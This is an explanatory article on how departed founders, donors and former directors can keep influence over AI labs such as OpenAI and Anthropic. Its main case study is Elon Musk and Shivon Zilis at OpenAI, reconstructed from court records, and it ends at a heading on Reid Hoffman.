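# Influence after leaving an AI lab's board: departed founders, donors and conflict-of-interest rules

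## What a board seat gives, and what remains when it is given up

A board of directors has the final legal authority over an organisation. At AI labs, founders and large donors often take the first seats. When one of them resigns, they immediately lose their vote and most of their formal duties. They keep their friendships, shared employees, donations already promised and what they know, and anyone managing the departure has to work out which of these ties matter. The best-documented case is Elon Musk's exit from OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI's stated reason was a potential conflict of interest (a tie or stake that could pull a director away from the organisation's interests) with the AI work at Tesla, Musk's car company. Huddleston reported in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (2018) that Musk would remain an adviser and donor.

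### What a director has and owes

Each director has one vote, which matters most when the board chooses or dismisses the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Boards also typically approve budgets, large contracts, new shares and any sale of the business. To inform their votes, directors receive board papers such as forecasts, legal advice and perhaps the safety results for an unreleased model. They can ask management for more information, and under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, a sitting director can go to court to inspect the company's records.

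On a board of seven or nine, one vote rarely decides the outcome by itself. Much of a director's influence comes from talking to the other directors before the vote, which someone without a seat can also do.

In return, a director owes a duty of care, which means preparing properly and deciding with reasonable diligence, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests (or a charity's purpose) before their own and other people's. Courts usually treat confidentiality as part of loyalty, so directors must keep board information private and use it only for the organisation. In an ordinary company, shareholders enforce these duties. Only they can elect, remove and sue directors, according to Anthropic's 2023 post on its governance, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A charity has no shareholders, so enforcement is mainly the responsibility of state attorneys general.

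Resignation ends the duties tied to making decisions. Former directors no longer have to prepare for meetings or oversee management, and they may usually join or start a competitor unless a contract forbids it. They are still answerable for breaches they committed in office, and they may not exploit confidential information or business opportunities that came to them through the seat. In Britain, under section 170 of the Companies Act 2006, the duty to avoid conflicts continues after departure for any property, information or opportunity that the person became aware of while a director. Delaware's courts have reached a broadly similar position case by case, and many companies add a confidentiality agreement so that they can sue for breach of contract instead.

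The surviving duties leave a large gap. They cover what a director learned while on the board, but not what a friend at the lab passes on a year later. The person who leaks that information, usually a sitting director or an employee, is the one who breaches a duty. The recipient gets into legal trouble only in narrower circumstances, such as knowingly helping a director to breach a duty or trading a listed company's shares on inside information.

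### The other roles

People who leave a board often keep or take on some other position. The table gives the usual terms in the United States, though a contract can change most of them.

| Role | Vote | Information | Duties to the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer (such as the chief executive) | None on the board, unless also a director | The fullest day-to-day access | Care and loyalty, plus an employment contract |
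| Adviser | None | Whatever the lab chooses to share | Usually only what a contract sets, such as confidentiality |
| Board observer | None, but may attend meetings | Board papers, minus anything the board withholds | Usually only what a contract sets |
| Donor | None | Public filings and whatever the lab volunteers | Generally none; conditions on a gift bind the lab |
| Investor | Votes shares; may have a contractual right to pick a director | Whatever the investment contract grants | Generally none, unless the investor controls the company |
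| Trustee with power to appoint directors | None on the board; elects and removes directors | Notice of certain major actions, and whatever the trust's terms grant | Owed mainly to the trust's purpose |

Titles are a poor guide to influence, because an adviser whom the chief executive phones every week may matter more than a director who skims the board papers. In the extreme case, UK law calls someone a shadow director if the directors usually follow that person's instructions even though the person is not formally a director, and it can impose directors' duties on them. Short of that extreme, the roles in the adviser and donor rows combine possible access with very few duties. Musk took on both roles when he left the board.

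### Why AI labs are a special case

Anthropic and OpenAI are worth very large sums, and the people with the final say over them may own little or none of the business. Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November 2026 with a value of $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). A few trustees who own no shares can choose most of its board. At OpenAI, a charity controls the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI has since reportedly sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that valuation, the same stake would be worth roughly $325 billion, ignoring dilution. A friendly conversation with one trustee or charity director can therefore affect far more money than it would at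 an ordinary nonprofit.

A donor who funded a lab's early years and then left its board has no stake to sell and no formal way to follow how the money is used, which is a strong motive for keeping up informal access. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to a 2026 federal court order in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit against the lab and its chief executive, Sam Altman. If he had invested that money in a start-up, he would have received shares he could sell on leaving, probably with votes and information rights attached. Donors' legal position is somewhat better than it used to be. The court let Musk pursue a claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, on the ground that a donor who creates such a trust can sue to enforce it.

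The number of people involved is also small. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and in 2023 became one of the first trustees with power over Anthropic's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, made Christiano a director. By then Christiano was also a senior adviser at the US government body that evaluates AI models, and is to step aside there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The Foundation's announcement mentioned the earlier OpenAI job and the government work but not the Anthropic trusteeship. Nothing here points to impropriety, and this history is much of what qualifies Christiano to oversee safety. A rule that barred everyone with a past tie to a rival would exclude many of the people who understand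 the technology.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs of the board. By 2017 its founders doubted that donations could cover the cost of the research, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. According to the order in *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion for rights to as much as $20 billion of profit. OpenAI also moved its employees and substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new arm. From then on, the nonprofit's directors governed a lab that belonged to a separate legal entity.

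OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced the profit caps. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

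A holder of 26% could normally lose a board election, but special voting rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the Group and replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who followed the restructuring closely, agrees that only the Foundation can appoint directors. But these critics read its right to remove directors as non-exclusive, which would mean that someone else can dismiss them too. On their reading, the Foundation can also halt the release of a model.

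OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Christiano's arrival in September brought the total to eleven. Nine of them also vote on the Group's board. The other two, Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, and Christiano, who joined that committee, attend Group meetings as non-voting observers. They still have more influence than most observers, because they are voting directors of the Foundation, which appoints the whole Group board. Because the boards overlap, a departed founder who is close to one director will nearly always have a contact on both.

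### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a single public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing and serves mainly to elect and remove directors. The number of board seats the trust fills rose in stages. Anthropic announced that trust appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trust is designed to have five trustees. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic named three others: Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Trustees own no shares and are paid only for their time. They choose their own successors in consultation with the company, so management has some say in who oversees it.

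The founders have a separate block of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven co-founders would receive one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Anthropic also allowed large enough majorities of stockholders to change the trust's power without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust.

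This structure's formal rules provide for founders' departures, but they don't address a former founder's friendships inside the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each "continuing" founder has one vote on how to use the special share, and the wording suggests that a founder who leaves loses that vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have gone and the special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

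Anthropic lists seven board members: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei (the president, who chairs the board), Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Narasimhan and Jay Kreps. The list is out of date, because Kreps resigned in May 2026, according to loops in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. loops guesses that the reason was a conflict of interest. In early October the trust had still not filled the seat, so its appointees were three of six directors and no longer a majority. loops adds that the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict in the vote. A resignation that removes one conflict can therefore shift control of the company until the seat is filled. A lab planning a departure should probably have the successor ready.

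### What can pass through a channel

A channel is any person, role, payment or agreement through which someone who has left a lab gets information from it or affects its decisions. Shivon Zilis is the obvious candidate at OpenAI, since the court in Musk's case described her as both an OpenAI board member and a Musk employee. Calling someone a channel does not establish whether they passed on information, influenced decisions or did both, and each claim needs different evidence.

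Information such as a launch date, a fundraising plan or the mood among senior staff can get out of the lab. This is comparatively easy to establish, because a forwarded paper or a text message is direct evidence of it. It does the most harm when the recipient runs or funds a competitor.

A former director can still advise or pressure a lab, but even a very well-informed one may have no effect on it. Advice works only if it persuades somebody, while pressure depends on something the lab stands to lose. In September 2017, while still on the board, Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. The threat's force came from his money, so a donor without a board seat could have made the same one. Showing that advice or pressure changed a decision is much harder than showing that the lab received it, because it requires some idea of what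 the board would have done otherwise.

Money and people can move in either direction, as when a donor pays a lab's rent or a former executive hires away its researchers. These moves often appear in financial accounts and job announcements, but a payment or a hire is weak evidence that secrets or instructions were also passed on.

Recusal, which means taking no part in a discussion or vote, protects the board's decision from a director's conflict of interest, but a director who has already read the papers can still pass them on. An information barrier limits such leaks by keeping certain papers and discussions from the person with the conflict.

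## Tracing a channel: Elon Musk and OpenAI after February 2018

Private contact between a lab and a former director seldom becomes public. Musk's contact with OpenAI did because he sued in August 2024, and the lawsuit forced both sides to hand over years of messages. Musk's side was slow to do so. Swift (2025) reported in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production* that the judge ordered Musk, Zilis and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, to search every message between them, rather than only search for particular keywords as litigants usually do. The trial followed in April and May 2026. OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, a result its lawyers discussed with The American Lawyer (2026), but the exhibits and testimony are still informative.

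This chronology relies mainly on the judge's January 2026 ruling on which claims should go to trial, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its background section mostly sets out undisputed facts, although the two sides disagreed about what those facts meant. The parties also signed a 56-paragraph statement of agreed facts covering donations, board membership and Microsoft's investments, according to an index of the trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data. Emails and texts from the time are the best evidence of who told what to whom. Testimony is weaker because the witnesses were recalling events up to ten years old and several had a stake in the outcome. Zilis began the case as Musk's co-plaintiff and dropped out at her own request before the trial, Gold reported in CNN's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became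 a key witness*.

### Who held which role on which date

Before reading messages for their content, an investigator should work out what position each person held on the day they wrote. It is not unusual for a donor to ask for inside news, but a director who arranges to pass it to a competitor may be breaching a duty. Two of the positions in this case need correcting.

The January ruling dates Musk's resignation from OpenAI's board to 20 February 2018, but on 25 March Zilis emailed him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a line resigning with effect from 20 February. Under Delaware's corporation statute, a resignation takes effect when the director delivers it, or later if it names a later date, so backdating the resignation would not have changed Musk's position before he delivered it.

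That email gives context for the most quoted texts in the case. In February 2018 Zilis asked Musk whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to start pulling away. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla. Gold and Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site that covered the trial, place the exchange after Musk had left the board. MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025) describes it as a conversation about his decision to leave, so it could also have taken place before the announcement.

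The exact day probably does not matter for the duty of loyalty. Musk did not send his resignation in February, and Zilis was still requesting it on 25 March. He was therefore formally still a director when he approved the flow of information and planned to hire away the lab's staff. Everyone treated him as gone after 20 February, and neither side in the lawsuit contested that date, so a court might give it some weight. But a lab's lawyer should not assume that a director's duties end on the day of the press release.

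The other correction is that Zilis was not yet on OpenAI's board in September 2017, though the ruling calls her a board member when it recounts emails from that month. When OpenAI announced Musk's departure, it named the remaining directors as Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Zilis was still discussing whether to join them in her email of 25 March 2018, and she testified that she served from 2020 to 2023, according to Local News Matters. The judge seems to have used her later title. In 2017 and 2018 Zilis was an unpaid adviser to OpenAI and worked for Musk's companies, so she owed stronger duties to Musk's side than to OpenAI.

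### Following the money

Musk's donations are the easiest part of the record to trace. He gave roughly $38 million, of which $12.7 million paid for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020, according to the ruling on FindLaw. The ruling also refers to $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017. He cannot have given that amount in all eight quarters, because those payments alone would total $40 million. Subtracting the rent leaves roughly $25 million, or about five quarterly payments. That fits Musk's testimony that he stopped them after he began to suspect in 2017 that the other founders were swindling him.

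Musk had agreed to "continue to donate and advise", and he gave just under $10 million after resigning, about a quarter of his total donations. All of it was for office space, and he made the last payment on 14 September 2020. Anyone relying on public statements could have overestimated his donations. According to the exhibit index on Hugging Face, Musk posted in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million.

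A lab tracing a donor's influence also has to ask who recommended each grant, because the payer's name can be misleading. Musk first gave through YC.org, a charity that received money on OpenAI's behalf while the lab waited for its own tax-exempt status. He later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, but can still recommend which charities receive it. An OpenAI accountant looking only at the legal source of a grant could have recorded Vanguard or Fidelity without identifying Musk.

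Paying the rent also created ordinary reasons for contact. In November 2017, Birchall and Zilis corresponded with an OpenAI manager about security guards and access controls at the Pioneer Building, the lab's San Francisco office. In December 2018, ten months after Musk's exit, Altman suggested continuing a conversation the next time Musk was at the building. None of these exchanges ties a rent payment to a particular decision. Musk had made a threat over funding in 2017, but the record contains no similar threat about the rent after he left.

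### A go-between from before the departure

Zilis became an adviser to OpenAI in 2016, volunteering ten hours a week, after turning down Brockman's offer to make her chief operating officer. She met Musk through the lab and later worked at Tesla, his rocket company SpaceX and his brain-implant company Neuralink. Musk described her at trial as a senior adviser and "chief of staff", according to Gold.

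By the summer of 2017 she was carrying messages between Musk and his co-founders, who were arguing about how to turn OpenAI into something that could raise billions of dollars. On 28 August she sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to settle, such as how long he would control a new company and how much time he would spend on it. She added that she was passing on their thinking, not advocating it. Seven minutes later Musk called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage the two men to start their own company.

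The other founders also relied on Zilis. In September Brockman used her to tell Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, and Altman gave her a similar assurance. In early October she relayed Musk's conditions for continuing, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He wanted two more board seats, and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they did. OpenAI calls her a "liaison" at this point. Brockman was in effect treating her as Musk's proxy, who could speak for him and take an answer back.

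This route stayed open after Musk left. In the March 2018 email, Zilis reported that Altman would accept her as a director if she stepped down once she became conflicted, though he worried that others would see a later exit as a burned bridge. She proposed to Musk that she remain an "ambiguous advisor" for the time being and asked him to tell her if he disagreed. In April, Altman and Brockman invited her onto an informal advisory board, and she again asked Musk what he would prefer. By then she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Neuralink and Tesla, but she offered to put more back into "OpenAI oversight" if he wished. She was letting Musk decide how much oversight she did and from which position, so she was working at least partly for him.

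### What reached Musk, and what followed

The table shows the main documented contacts after the February texts.

| Date | Contact | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March 2018 | Zilis tells Musk that OpenAI has dropped a planned sale of digital tokens and that Altman is considering investments with returns capped at 50 times | OpenAI continues to develop the capped-return plan |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman sends Musk the draft OpenAI Charter, a statement of the lab's principles, and asks for comments | Musk replies "Sounds fine" within the hour |
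| 23 April 2018 | Zilis reports that Altman wants to move on a first investment round within four to six weeks | Musk and Altman have a call pencilled in |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm | Musk does not respond |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman describes research plans and a possible move from Google's computers to Microsoft's | Musk offers to meet that week |
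| 26 December 2018 | Musk tells the founders that OpenAI needs billions of dollars a year to matter beside Google | OpenAI continues preparing its for-profit arm |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sends Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI LP and asks for advice on a multibillion-dollar investment | Musk does not respond |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in the new arm | Altman agrees within minutes |
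| 23 October 2022 | Musk complains to Altman about OpenAI's reported $20 billion valuation | Altman consults Zilis and replies; Microsoft invests in January |
| 18 February 2023 | Altman assures Musk that OpenAI's hiring will not hurt Tesla | No change in hiring is documented |

Some of this information was valuable. Musk heard about the capped-return idea almost a year before OpenAI announced it, while he was trying to build up AI research at Tesla. The March email that described OpenAI's fundraising and its likely next director also discussed candidates for Tesla's AI team, under another heading. Whatever her intent, Zilis was following both OpenAI's finances and Tesla's hiring.

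However, Altman himself gave Musk much of the most detailed material, including the draft Charter and the draft terms, so cutting Zilis off would not have stopped those drafts from reaching him. Altman was consulting a donor who had publicly agreed to keep advising, which is different from leaking. The board was the right body to judge whether this was wise, and it should have known how much its chief executive was sharing with someone who was also recruiting OpenAI's staff.

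The written record also omits some of what was communicated. In the December 2018 email, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware but said he would rather not put either in writing. But some of what Musk knew came from outside OpenAI. When he complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI, he was responding to press reports about a licensing deal. An investigator has to exclude what the recipient could have read in the news before treating his knowledge as evidence of a channel.

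The evidence that Zilis passed information to Musk is much weaker for her years on the board. She testified that as a director she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. The clearest examples of her reporting to Musk date from 2017 and 2018, when she was not on the board, and do not show that she continued once she owed OpenAI a director's duties. It remains possible that she did, since the two could talk at home without leaving messages.

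OpenAI also alleges that Zilis, while a director, knew about Musk's plan for a rival AI company before it was public and did not tell the lab. On 25 February 2023 she told a friend that she had to leave the board because Musk's "effort has become well known". The wording suggests that she had known about it for some time, but does not establish how long. Musk started the rival company, xAI, in March 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline of the dispute.

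### How OpenAI's leaders used the same route

Altman and Brockman had their own reasons to keep Zilis close. When Musk complained about the valuation in October 2022, Altman sent her a screenshot and asked what she suggested. She advised him not to text back immediately. He then showed her a draft that repeated an old offer of shares in the for-profit arm, sent it, and told her how Musk answered. She was then an OpenAI director, helping its chief executive handle one of his harshest critics. OpenAI says she helped its leaders deal with Musk's moods when he lashed out.

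Brockman testified that the board let Zilis stay because she had described her relationship with Musk as platonic, Gold reported. By then she had told Altman and Brockman, in July 2022, that Musk was the father of her children. A board in this position has a practical incentive to keep a conflicted colleague, because losing her also means losing its easiest way to reach the other side. Any later assessment of the decision should consider what management gained from her tie to Musk as well as what it might have given away.

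### Recruiting for Tesla

OpenAI's clearest loss was of staff, and it began while Musk was unambiguously a director. By OpenAI's account, in early 2017 he asked the lab to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Brockman, Sutskever and two researchers, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy, spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy for Tesla. By January 2018 Karpathy was advising Musk on OpenAI's chances against Google. The ruling attributes to Musk the proposal that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla as a "cash cow", but the words were Karpathy's. Musk forwarded them to the other founders, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

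Musk was also considering a full AI laboratory at Tesla. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed Zilis one of her 2017 emails about an event to launch one, with draft answers to likely questions. She testified that the plan "never got legs", according to Business Standard. She also confirmed that there had been talk of offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, called that an inducement to abandon the mission. Musk's emails from early 2018 support a more sympathetic explanation. He argued that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google without far more money and that only Tesla could realistically provide it, though he thought the chance of success was small even with Tesla's money.

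Both explanations can be true, but neither removes the conflict. Even if a director sincerely believes that the staff would do more good at his own company, the other directors should make the decision. Musk faced questions at trial about whether his recruiting had breached his duty to OpenAI. The February texts are good evidence of what he intended, but Karpathy is the only hire named in the record, and he moved before the texts were sent.

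In the October 2017 conditions, Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to recruit OpenAI's people, but they never agreed. According to OpenAI, one of their worries, months before he left, was that Musk himself could start a competitor without consequence.

### How much Musk understood

The two sides agree that Musk received information about OpenAI, but disagree about whether it was enough for him to understand what the lab was becoming. OpenAI says he accepted in 2017 that the lab needed a for-profit arm, left after failing to get control of it, and followed its creation at every stage. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy used documents to show that he had known about the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing. He declined but described himself as "supportive in spirit", Local News Matters reported. Savitt told The American Lawyer that Musk was the only witness to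 testify that Altman and Brockman had made false promises about the lab's future structure.

Musk says he received reassuring but incomplete information. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new arm understood they should never expect a profit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap on those profits, which was above $250 billion. Nor was there evidence that Altman had told him the lab was moving substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit. In March 2018 Altman had described to Microsoft a new commercial venture in AI training hardware and services. Zilis's updates that spring covered the capped-return financing but not this venture. A senior Microsoft executive wondered at the time whether OpenAI's large donors knew about the plans.

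Brockman's private notes also support Musk's case. In November 2017 he wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they converted three months later. OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions, and that the founders refused them to avoid misleading Musk. The surrounding notes make that reading plausible, but they also record that the founders wanted Musk out.

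OpenAI had an interest in presenting the flow of information to Musk as full and open, because the better informed he had been, the stronger its argument that he had sued too late. Musk had the opposite interest. Judging by the documents alone, he knew early that OpenAI was creating a for-profit arm with limited returns, but it is much less clear that he knew how large those returns could be or how little would remain in the nonprofit.

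### Whether Musk changed any decisions

To show that Musk steered OpenAI after 2018, an investigator would need a record of what he wanted and when, a way for that preference to reach someone with power over the decision, and a change of course that other causes do not explain better. Most of the contacts in the table do not meet these conditions. Musk approved the Charter without asking for changes. He ignored the terms of the for-profit arm, and OpenAI went ahead. Altman had been working on the capped-return structure since the spring of 2018, before Musk demanded that December that the lab raise billions, so its later fundraising is weak evidence that it followed his advice.

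It is hard to show that Musk changed OpenAI's decisions, even for the period when he had a vote. In January 2018 he refused to support a plan to sell digital tokens, and the founders dropped it. Brockman told him that his decision was in line with how their own thinking had changed. Safety staff had also objected, so the founders might well have dropped the plan without him.

The best examples of Musk's influence after his departure are small, and came from his direct dealings with Altman. One is the March 2019 request about Musk's lack of a financial interest. The other followed a post on 17 February 2023, in which Musk wrote that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The next day Altman texted him that the public attacks hurt and asked what OpenAI should do differently. He also said that he had checked on the lab's recruiting from Tesla and would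 make sure it did no harm, which was an offer to restrain OpenAI's hiring for the benefit of Musk's company. The messages appear in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026).

Fear of Musk may have mattered more than any instruction from him. Altman testified that Musk's exit made people wonder about funding and whether he would "take a vengeance on us", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Notes from a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 show that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to think through Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become closed. Microsoft still invested another $2 billion the following March. In February 2025 Musk tried to buy the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit through a group led by xAI, which offered $97.4 billion. The board refused.

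As a director, Zilis voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Musk later said that this deal was when the other founders stole the charity. The vote is stronger evidence of her independence because she knew beforehand that he was unhappy. Altman had shown her an October 2022 complaint in which Musk called OpenAI's new valuation a "bait and switch". She testified that her relationship with Musk did not affect her work on the board and that her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity.

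One vote cannot settle whether Musk directed her, though. If the other directors were going to approve the deal anyway, a dissent would have achieved nothing and might have made them trust her less, a risk that someone wanting to keep information flowing would have avoided. Her view of OpenAI later moved towards Musk's. She attributed this to his criticism of the deal and to Nadella's part in restoring Altman after the board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, when she was no longer a director. On balance, the record gives no good reason to think that Musk directed her votes. The evidence most likely to change that assessment would be her messages with him in the weeks before the Microsoft vote and minutes showing what she argued for at board meetings.

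## Checking for other channels: donors, investors, former executives and observers

Few departures end in a lawsuit like Musk's, so anyone assessing them has to start from ties visible in announcements, grant pages, staff lists and share filings. The table lists eight kinds of ties worth checking, with a case for each.

| Channel | Case | What passed through it | How it became known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
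| Donor with a seat | Open Philanthropy at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | $30 million, advice, and regular access to staff meetings | The donor's grant page |
| Donor without a seat | Gabe Newell at OpenAI, 2018 | $20 million; the content of any advice is unknown | Evidence in Musk's lawsuit |
| Investor who left the board | Reid Hoffman at OpenAI, 2023 | No known leak; he kept a seat at Microsoft and a stake in a rival | His own announcement |
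| Executive off the board | Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023 to March 2024 | Views on who should join the new board | OpenAI's announcements and texts from the lawsuit |
| Board observer | Microsoft at OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Access to board meetings | OpenAI's announcement and Microsoft's letter giving up the seat |
| Founder with special votes | Anthropic's seven co-founders | Joint control of 50.1% of general shareholder votes | Anthropic's share filing |
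| Large investor without votes | Amazon and Alphabet at Anthropic | Money and computing capacity | Anthropic's share filing |
| Relative | Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | A job and some share awards; no known leak | A LinkedIn profile and Anthropic's share filing |

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. As part of the arrangement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined the lab's board and was to oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same terms on its site. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this broader proposal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that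 the case for the grant depended on the partnership, although the grantmaker thought the money would probably do some good without it.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, for all-hands and other meetings. That is far more contact than most charity directors have with staff. He expected to argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to build relationships with top researchers and learn more about the field. So it planned from the start to both receive information and influence decisions, and it said so on a public page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication.

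It is much harder to say what the seat achieved. Open Philanthropy intended to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it is hard to tell what a director changed from what would have happened anyway. One account in the same discussion describes Altman's attitude in 2017 as closer to a friendly invitation than to a sale. If that is right, OpenAI gave up little by offering the seat, and the size of the grant is a poor guide to how much leverage came with the seat.

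At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged, largely on its technical advisers' views, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs that best fitted its criteria. It did not name the advisers who gave those views, so Amodei and Christiano may not have been among them. Still, two employees of the lab were advising the grantmaker that was about to fund it. A lab tracing a donor's influence should also check whether its own employees advise the donor.

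Readers could learn about these ties only because Open Philanthropy chose to publish them. Five months later it stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took down most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the basic case for a grant. For its other grants, the lack of a published tie is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

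The family tie became more important after the grant. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018 and rose to vice president of safety and policy, so Karnofsky, a director responsible for overseeing safety, was married to someone running part of it. She and her brother left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with five colleagues in January 2021. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year. An investigator would want the exact date of his resignation and a list of the board papers he received after the Amodeis decided to leave, because his wife was setting up a competitor for some of that period.

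In September 2021 OpenAI announced a new director, Helen Toner. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded since the center's founding. Two years later she was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. These facts do not make her Karnofsky's proxy, and her background in AI policy was a good reason to appoint her. But a donor's outlook can remain on a board through a like-minded successor, even if the donor never contacts anyone there again. Records of who proposed the successor and which other candidates the board considered would help show whether the donor influenced the choice.

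### Gabe Newell's money and advice

Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve, gave OpenAI $20,008,279 in 2018. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* attributes the figure to a court submission of undisputed facts, in which it is the second-largest contribution from a donor other than Musk. OpenAI's website listed Newell as a donor at the time but didn't give an amount.

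Gabe Newell also had an advisory role, which is known from the April 2018 email in which Zilis told Musk that she had been invited to join an informal advisory board. She wrote that its membership was "just Gabe Newell so far". That is good evidence that he was the only member on 23 April 2018, but it doesn't establish how long this lasted or whether the board ever met. OpenAI's leaders had considered him for the formal board earlier that year, with Musk in favour, according to another set of emails described in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*.

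Newell also had a business connection to the lab. Valve owns Dota 2, the video game that OpenAI was using as its main public test of AI, and that August OpenAI's system played professional teams at Valve's own tournament. The Zilis email included an update on the Dota project, which was going better than expected and was making some staff worry that human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. Newell could have learned about the project's progress as a donor, an adviser or the head of Valve, so an investigator who found that he knew something about it would struggle to tell which role the information came through.

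The published emails contain no advice from Newell to OpenAI. They include a friendly exchange with Musk about brain implants, in which Musk gave him technical details of Neuralink's animal experiments and called them highly confidential. Musk was entitled to share his own company's information, but the exchange shows how informally people in this circle shared sensitive material.

Newell's connection with OpenAI seems to have continued through a shared investment. In January 2026 he invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that lists OpenAI as an investor and research partner, PC Gamer reported. Newell has his own company in the same field, so he had reason to invest regardless of his old donation. But a check limited to OpenAI's own list of donors and advisers would have missed the connection. Shared investments are therefore worth checking, particularly for donors who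 also run technology companies.

### Reid Hoffman's other seats

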